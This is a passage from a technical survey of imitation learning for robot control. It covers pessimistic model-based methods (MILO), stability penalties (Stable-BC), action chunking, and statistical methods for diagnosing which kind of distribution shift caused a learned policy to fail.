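2. Estimate how uncertain the model is about each action in each state, and set a penalty that grows with the uncertainty.
3. Train a policy inside the model so that its states and actions resemble the expert's, while adding the penalty to its loss.

The penalty makes the method *pessimistic*, meaning it treats unfamiliar situations as bad. Without it, the policy might exploit an error in the model, such as an imaginary shortcut back to the centre. In practice, Chang and colleagues train several neural networks on the same data and base the penalty on the largest disagreement between the networks' predictions.

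Let σ(s, a) be a limit on the model's error for action a in state s, n the number of expert decisions, and N the number of cost functions under consideration. Then with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the learner's extra cost is at most

8T² × (the expert's average of the smaller of σ and 1) + 2T × √[ln(2N/δ)/(2n)].

The first term averages the model's uncertainty only over the expert's states and actions, so the extra recordings need to cover what the expert does, but not everything the learner might do. With enough of these recordings, the first term disappears and the rest of the bound grows linearly with T. Chang and colleagues contrast this with a bound for cloning that grows as T². However, MILO's theory also assumes a realizable expert, and if the expert is deterministic as well, the bound for cloning is also linear in T by the log-loss argument above.

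Chang and colleagues tested MILO on five simulated walking and running tasks. Each task had a million extra samples from policies that earned between 25% and 66% of the expert's reward. MILO outperformed cloning on all five tasks, whether cloning used the expert's data alone or all the data together, and came close to the expert on three. On the hardest task, a humanoid, MILO had only 100 expert decisions. They made the expert datasets this small because cloning can do well on these tasks with a single complete expert run. When they removed the penalty on two of the tasks, MILO generally did worse.

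The MILO experiments varied the coverage by replacing the extra data with samples from worse policies. The table gives MILO's reward as a share of the expert's.

| Task | Original extra data | From a policy about half as good | From random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95% | 66% | 42% |
| Walker2d | 72% | 27% | 23% |
| HalfCheetah | 96% | 1% | 1% |
| Ant | 102% | 99% | 21% |
| Humanoid | 88% | 72% | 8% |

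We would expect this drop if poorer policies reach fewer of the expert's states, although a policy's reward is only a rough indicator of how many it reaches. The method can also fail abruptly, as it does on HalfCheetah.

This approach replaces new expert labels with the assumption that a good response to a mistake leads back to the expert's usual states and actions. That is reasonable for lane-keeping. But after a collision, a good driver would stop the car, so a policy that tried to resume normal driving would be imitating the wrong behavior.

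### Training the policy to return

A learner can also aim to return to the demonstrations without any extra recordings, if an engineer knows how the robot moves. Suppose a robot's action sets its velocity, and near a demonstrated position the learned velocity changes by k times the robot's deviation e. Then

rate of change of e = k × e.

The deviation doubles about every 1.4 seconds with k = 0.5 per second and halves in the same time with k = −0.5. Both policies take the same action at the demonstrated position, so their ordinary cloning loss is the same.

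*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to the loss that penalizes positive values of k. With several dimensions, k becomes a matrix, and the term penalizes the positive real parts of its eigenvalues, which mean that small deviations grow. Calculating the matrix requires a model of the robot's dynamics.

The two-system example from earlier shows what this knowledge contributes. There, the recordings were the same in both systems, but the systems needed opposite corrections. An engineer who knows which system the robot is in can choose a correction that works. (In that example time moves in steps, so the condition is that deviations shrink from one step to the next.)

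Robots also react to things whose dynamics nobody has modeled, such as the puck in a game of air hockey. Suppose the puck's state differs from the demonstrated one by at most ε, and the robot's velocity changes by m times that difference. If k is negative, the robot's deviation eventually stays within about |m|ε/|k|. Stable-BC therefore also penalizes strong reactions to the environment. The bound that Mehta and colleagues give for the general case is much looser than the one from this simple calculation, because it grows exponentially with time even when the robot is stable.

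The penalties can conflict with the task. A robot that ignores the puck can't hit it, and a robot that only seeks stability may stop moving. At a fork in the road, cars that start close together need to move apart, but the penalty pushes nearby paths together. The designer has to choose weights that balance stability against imitation. The guarantee is also local because it relies on a linear approximation around the demonstrated states, so it offers little assurance for a robot that is already far from them.

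In a driving simulation, Stable-BC had lower costs than behavior cloning and than CCIL, a method that creates additional examples with a learned dynamics model. This also held when the other driver stopped making way or the car started in unfamiliar places. In a simulated drone flight through obstacles, Stable-BC reached a high success rate with fewer demonstrations than DART.

In a test on a real robot arm, ten people each spent about two and a half minutes teaching the arm to hit a puck repeatedly against the far side of a table. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of one person's data, Stable-BC made significantly more successful hits in a row than cloning. When Mehta and colleagues combined everyone's data, for a total of 20 minutes, the two methods performed about equally well, so the stability term was most useful when there was little data.

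### Carrying out several actions at a time

With *action chunking*, the policy looks at the state, chooses several actions and carries them all out before it looks again. This delays the policy's reactions to its mistakes, which can reduce drift if those reactions make the mistakes worse.

In the two-system example, suppose the car is in system A but the learner has settled on the expert's policy for system B. It responds to every deviation in the wrong direction, and the deviation grows by a factor of 2.4 per decision. Now suppose the learner plans a chunk of several actions from its mistaken idea of the system. It expects the first action to remove the deviation, the second to deal with a side effect of the first, and the rest to be zero. While it carries out those zeros, the system's natural stability takes over. Without new gusts, the deviation at the end of each chunk relative to its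 start is as follows.

| Actions per chunk | Deviation after one chunk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as large |
| 2 | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 0.39 times |
| 6 | 0.16 times |

With five or more actions per chunk, the deviation decays over time, although the learner's model of the system is still wrong. Planning six actions, executing only the first and then planning again would be no better than choosing one action at a time.

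Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic and exponentially stable without any feedback, that the policy changes smoothly with the state, and that it would be stable in the system it implicitly expects. That system doesn't have to resemble the real one. If the chunks are long enough, then

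squared deviation from the expert's path ≤ a constant × squared error on the expert's states,

and the constant doesn't depend on the horizon. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy, so fairly short chunks can be enough. This doesn't contradict the earlier result on exponential errors, which doesn't cover chunked policies.

Researchers have also credited chunking with making better use of incomplete observations, handling experts who solve a task in several ways, and learning better internal representations. To separate the effect of stability from that of incomplete observations, Zhang and colleagues used a simulated tool-hanging task where the policy sees the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while training the policy to predict more actions had a smaller, temporary effect.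 This fits their theory that a policy gains stability only from the actions it executes without a new observation.

Committing to several actions at once slows reactions. A car that has committed to its next ten actions can't brake for a pedestrian until it has finished them, and a deterministic theory doesn't account for such surprises. The stability assumption is also strong. It is plausible for a robot arm whose low-level controller pulls it towards each target position, but not for a balanced broom, which falls further with every action taken without feedback.

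Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that, for systems that are unstable without feedback, no algorithm that learns only from the expert's ordinary recordings can rule out exponentially growing errors in the worst case. They therefore add noise to some of the demonstrations, as DART does, but they keep the size of the noise fixed and collect the data only once. Keeping some demonstrations free of noise is important because noise shifts the expert's path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs can inherit the shift.

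In a HalfCheetah experiment, enough simple noise worked about as well as methods that collect data over several rounds. On the humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger and DART, though the published curves have no error bars. In the earlier DART experiments, noise that didn't match the learner's errors produced poor policies, so it remains unsettled how much the shape of the noise matters.

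## How can one tell which shift caused a failure?

A remedy can work even when the diagnosis that suggested it is wrong. Reweighting by action cut the driving learner's error from 18.1% to 6.4%, although label shift was the wrong diagnosis. A safer way to identify the cause is to work out what each diagnosis predicts and then collect data that could contradict those predictions.

| Diagnosis | Inputs | Expert labels for the same input | Inputs behind each expert label |
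|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | change | stay the same | usually change |
| Label shift | usually change | usually change, as Bayes' rule predicts | stay the same |
| Concept shift | may stay the same | change | usually change |

With a deterministic expert, label shift is a special case of covariate shift, and only the last column sets it apart.

### Splitting the gap

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a general method for dividing a rise in error between changed inputs and changed labels. In imitation learning, this is the rise from held-out error to on-policy error. Let R_expert(x) be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert label on input x in the recordings, and R_learner(x) the same rate when the learner drives. The learner responds to x the same way in both cases, so the two rates can differ only if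 the expert's labels for x differ.

To compare the rates fairly, the method averages both over one shared distribution S, which is largest where an input is common in both drives:

S(x) is proportional to d_expert(x) × d_learner(x) ÷ [d_expert(x) + d_learner(x)].

Write E_S for an average over S. The gap then has three parts:

on-policy error − held-out error =

E_S[R_expert] − held-out error (familiar inputs)

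\+ E_S[R_learner − R_expert] (changed labels)

\+ on-policy error − E_S[R_learner] (new inputs).

The familiar-inputs part is large when the inputs common to both drives are harder than the average recorded input. The new-inputs part is large when the learner does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the recordings.

The split needs overlap because R_expert(x) is undefined for an input the expert never saw. In Janson's three-state problem, with the earlier figures, S excludes the bad state, so practically the whole gap of 9.9 percentage points is attributed to new inputs, whatever the right action in that state is. A large new-inputs part therefore shows where the learner fails, but it can't show that the expert's old rule still holds there.

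The table applies the formula to the original driving learner and to the learner whose camera confuses the centre with far drift. The figures are rounded.

| | Original learner, input is the state | Camera learner, input is the image | Camera learner, input is the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | 2.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Familiar inputs | +1.5 | +0.2 | +97.8 |
| Changed labels | 0 | +97.6 | 0 |
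| New inputs | +14.1 | 0 | 0 |
| On-policy error | 18.1% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns describe the same car on the same road. As before, the diagnosis depends on whether the input is the image or the state.

Cai and colleagues warn that the division between familiar and new inputs can be somewhat arbitrary, but it can still suggest a remedy. They trained a model to predict from census data whether a person has a job, and created the shifts themselves so that they knew what caused each drop in accuracy. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, most of the drop came from new inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, familiar inputs accounted for more of the drop, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

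An analyst can estimate the parts without knowing the state distributions by training a classifier to tell the learner's inputs from the expert's, using equal numbers of each. Each of the expert's recorded examples is weighted by the probability that it came from the learner, and each of the learner's examples by the probability that it came from the expert, so no weight exceeds 1. In the driving example, a recorded far-drift decision counts 2.5 times as much as one in the centre, whereas with density-ratio weights it would count 25 times as much.

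### Comparing the states, then asking for labels

The first test is whether the same classifier can tell which driver a state came from. In the original driving example, the best possible classifier is right 67% of the time on states from an even mix of the two drives, compared with 50% by chance. There is little sign of covariate shift if a good classifier can't beat chance. Accuracy above chance shows that the inputs have changed, but label shift would usually change them too, and the difference may be harmless, such as a different time of day. The drift that Lauffer and colleagues measured in software agents is evidence of this kind.

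The classifier's accuracy is also a poor measure of how much harm a change does. For the camera learner, the best classifier would correctly identify the driver from an image only 54% of the time, although the learner eventually gets every decision wrong.

The expert then labels a random sample of the learner's states to estimate the on-policy error rate. With 200 independent labels and a true rate of 18%, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points. Neighboring decisions in one drive are not independent, so the sample should cover many episodes, including successful ones.

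If the on-policy error is no higher than the held-out error, a shift did not make the learner disagree with the expert more often. The failure may instead come from a few mistakes with serious consequences, or from a fault outside the policy. *Physical AI* gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup, perhaps because the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable or the movement came too late. A correct action that the robot carries out late would still count as agreement with the expert.

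The expert should also relabel some of the recorded states in the same way. Participants in the study by Laskey and colleagues often couldn't reproduce their own steering in a labeling interface. Without this control, an analyst could mistake such inconsistency for a change in the right action.

### Labels at matched inputs

Once the learner's states are labelled with the right actions, the analyst can compare those labels with the demonstrated actions for the same inputs. They match for the original driving learner, but for the camera learner the right action for an image that looks centred differs from the demonstrated one.

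The comparison has to be made input by input. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) points out that a test of whether two whole datasets differ can't replace this comparison, because the datasets differ whenever their inputs do. It also notes that researchers often assume covariate shift but have seldom tested the assumption formally.

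Exact matches are rare when inputs are continuous, which is a theoretical problem as well as a practical one. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves that, without further assumptions, a test that limits false alarms for every possible pair of distributions has no power to detect a real change. Roughly speaking, the expert's rule might vary between any two inputs, however close, so different labels at neighboring inputs don't prove that the rule has changed.

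The usual solution is to assume that the expert acts similarly in similar states. This is reasonable for steering along a lane, but it fails in front of an obstacle, where a difference of a few centimetres in position may change whether the expert passes on the left or the right.

*A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) provides a test of the covariate shift hypothesis. If the test finds no change in the distribution of labels given inputs, covariate shift remains plausible, but a small sample may have missed a real difference. In *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022), Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues fit a model of the labels given the inputs, replace the new labels with random draws from it many times, and check whether the real labels look unusual compared with the draws. This method controls false alarms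 only as well as the fitted model describes the labels.

### Inputs behind each action

To test for label shift, the analyst groups both data sets by expert label and compares the inputs within each group. In the driving example, the inputs labeled "steer back" have a different mix of slight and far drift in the two data sets, which rules out label shift.

Maia Polo and colleagues turn this comparison into a test by shuffling, within each label, the tags that record which dataset each example came from. If label shift holds, the real tags should look no different from the shuffled ones. The test needs a limited number of labels, so steering angles must be binned. It also assumes that examples are independent, which consecutive video frames are not, so using one frame per episode would be safer.

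They also measure every change on the same scale, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The total change splits in two ways:

total = inputs + labels given inputs = labels + inputs given labels.

For the original driving learner, this gives

0.69 = 0.69 + 0 = 0.37 + 0.32.

Covariate shift predicts the zero. Label shift predicts zero where the value is 0.32, so it leaves nearly half of the change unexplained. These numbers measure how much the distributions differ, which may not match how much harm the differences do. They are also infinite if the learner reaches a state the expert never visited, a case the method excludes.

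### Adding or removing a variable

If the labels differ at matched inputs, the policy may lack a variable that the expert uses. Cai and colleagues created this situation by leaving education out of their census data. A model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Using their method, they attributed much of the drop to changed labels. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

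Better performance after adding a variable to the input is weak evidence that its absence caused the failure, since a useful input helps even when nothing has shifted. If it was the only missing variable, the part of the gap due to changed labels should shrink towards zero, as it does for the camera learner once the input is the true state. If that part doesn't shrink towards zero, the new variable was not the missing one, or not the only one.

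Removing a suspect input tests whether the policy relies on it too much. If the policy then does worse on the recordings but better on the road, the input was misleading it. The test doesn't show which kind of shift occurred, because removing an input can help with either kind. Hiding the dashboard light helps a driving policy even though the right action for the full image never changed. Hiding the compass helps the traveler because the right action for a given compass reading changed.

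A network can also discard information that its sensors record. Cai and colleagues examined DANN, a method that trains a network's internal features so that a classifier can't distinguish old inputs from new ones. On satellite images, DANN reduced the loss from changed inputs but increased the loss from changes in which labels go with given features, and accuracy on the new images was no better than with ordinary training. An analyst can check for discarded information by comparing old and new labels twice, once where the raw observations match and once where the features match. If the labels differ only when the features are matched, the network has probably merged situations that need different actions.

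### Testing an explanation of long action sequences

Action chunking, in which a policy carries out several actions before looking again, is often thought to work because it reduces compounding errors. Zhang and colleagues proved that it can reduce them. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is the main reason it works in practice. They reduced compounding errors in another way, by adding corrections in the states the policy reaches. If the explanation is right, these corrections should help short action sequences most, and the best sequence length should fall towards one action.

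Zeng and colleagues trained policies to control a simulated robot that had to pick up a table leg and screw it into a table top. Each policy received the last two frames, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new frames. They trained some policies on 200 demonstrations from a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe. They trained others on 200 demonstrations from a version of that expert with human-like habits, including pauses of up to 16 steps and repeated alignment movements.

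For each expert and each of five sequence lengths, they let the policy act until it had failed 50 times. One person marked the moment each failure began, and the scripted expert took over from there. They added 40 successful corrections to the training data, retrained the policy and repeated the process twice more. In all, that person marked 1,500 failures.

The corrections made the best sequence length slightly shorter for the expert without habits and did not noticeably change it for the one with habits. Adding demonstrations beyond 200 had a similarly small effect, although with only 100, even the policy trained on the expert without habits did best with four actions at a time. Changing the expert mattered much more, since carrying out one action at a time worked best without the habits, but an intermediate length worked best with them or with a human expert. The contrast between human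 and scripted experts also appeared in three other simulated tasks. Zeng and colleagues conclude that compounding errors matter, but less than the expert's dependence on history.

Suppose, for example, that an expert looks at an unchanging scene for ten decisions, waits at the first nine and moves at the tenth. For a policy that sees only recent frames, waiting is right nine times in ten, so it may wait forever. An expert who had already waited that long would move. As with the camera that confuses two states, this is concept shift if the input is taken to be the recent frames, and covariate shift if it is taken to be the full history. A policy that outputs a sequence of ten actions, starting when the pause starts, can reproduce the pause correctly.

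The evidence from the corrections is limited because they covered one simulated task and began only after a visible deviation, so they may have left much of the compounding error in place. The corrections for the expert with habits contained the same habits, which Zeng and colleagues say may have reinforced the ambiguity. The comparison between experts is more convincing because it changes the suspected cause directly.

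Their explanation also implies that a policy with a longer memory should no longer need long sequences. They tested this on a real robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle, with 20 trials per setting.

| Frames the policy sees | Success with 2 actions at a time | Success with 8 actions at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 60% |

The margins of error are wide, but the pattern reversed as predicted, and the same thing happened when the robot had to slide a paper slip into a small bag.

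*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) separates two effects of long action sequences. The policy decides less often, and most of its actions depend on an old observation. A "delayed" policy has only the second effect, because it chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. The table gives success rates on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and on Tool Hang, a single task that requires precision.

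| How the policy acts | Libero-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|
| One action, current observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Several actions at a time | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action, older observation | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action, observation of randomly varying age | 93.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, the improvement clearly did not come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation contains less accumulated error, so it looks more like the expert's data. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half of the gain, and varying the delay recovered most of the rest. They compare varying the delay to using an ensemble, in which several imperfect predictors together do better than one.

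They also found little correlation across the Libero tasks between how much the demonstrations depended on history and how much long sequences helped, which is hard to reconcile with Zeng and colleagues' conclusion. The amount of data may explain some of the difference. Libero provides 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues found that compounding errors mattered more when data were scarce.

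The success of long sequences could therefore have had several causes, and the same is true of other remedies. If expert labels on the learner's states improve a policy, the gain may come from which states were labeled or from having more data. Training a second copy of the policy with an equal number of additional labels on the expert's own states would help to separate the two.

### Optimisation, capacity and inconsistent experts

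Training itself can produce a policy that has low held-out loss but performs badly when it acts. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) made imitation as easy as they could in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*. In a simulated walking task, a deterministic expert supplied 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, and the learner's network could represent the expert's policy. The held-out loss fell smoothly, but the reward swung sharply, even between consecutive training updates.

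The swings persisted when the learner received fresh expert runs at every update, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Changing the size or type of network didn't stop them, nor did standard methods against overfitting. Larger batches of examples and smaller updates helped but slowed training. Keeping a running average of the network's weights also helped, with essentially no drawback. Block and colleagues conclude that each update leaves a little random noise in the weights, which the loop between actions and states amplifies.

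This explanation is compatible with covariate shift, because a noisy policy can still reach unfamiliar states. Splitting the error gap shows where a policy fails but doesn't identify what caused its first mistakes. An engineer can check for this noise by running several nearby checkpoints from the same training run. If their results vary widely while their held-out losses are similar, averaging their weights is an easier first step than collecting new labels.

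Training on plenty of labels from the learner's states should help distinguish a model that is too small from one that had too little data. A model that only lacked data should then fit the labels, but one that can get just two of the three driving states right will still fail in the third. Inconsistent labels can also keep the training error high. A larger model may memorize them, but that won't lower its error on held-out data, so a lower held-out error with the larger model suggests that the original was too small.

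The recordings can also show whether a demonstrator's actions depend on more than the current observation. Lazzati and colleagues found that the observation from ten steps earlier predicted people's actions on Libero-90 better than the current one did. If people had acted on the current observation alone, the earlier one could not have contained more information about their actions. In one task, people paused when the gripper reached a drawer handle, and a policy that used only the current observation made its largest prediction errors there.

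Filtering demonstrations can make them depend on history even when the expert has no memory. Zhang and colleagues found that long sequences helped on Tool Hang with an expert that acted only on the fully visible state, which seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues suggest that, because this expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, discarding its failures may have made the remaining demonstrations depend on history. They also suggest that the training set may instead have been small enough for compounding errors to dominate.
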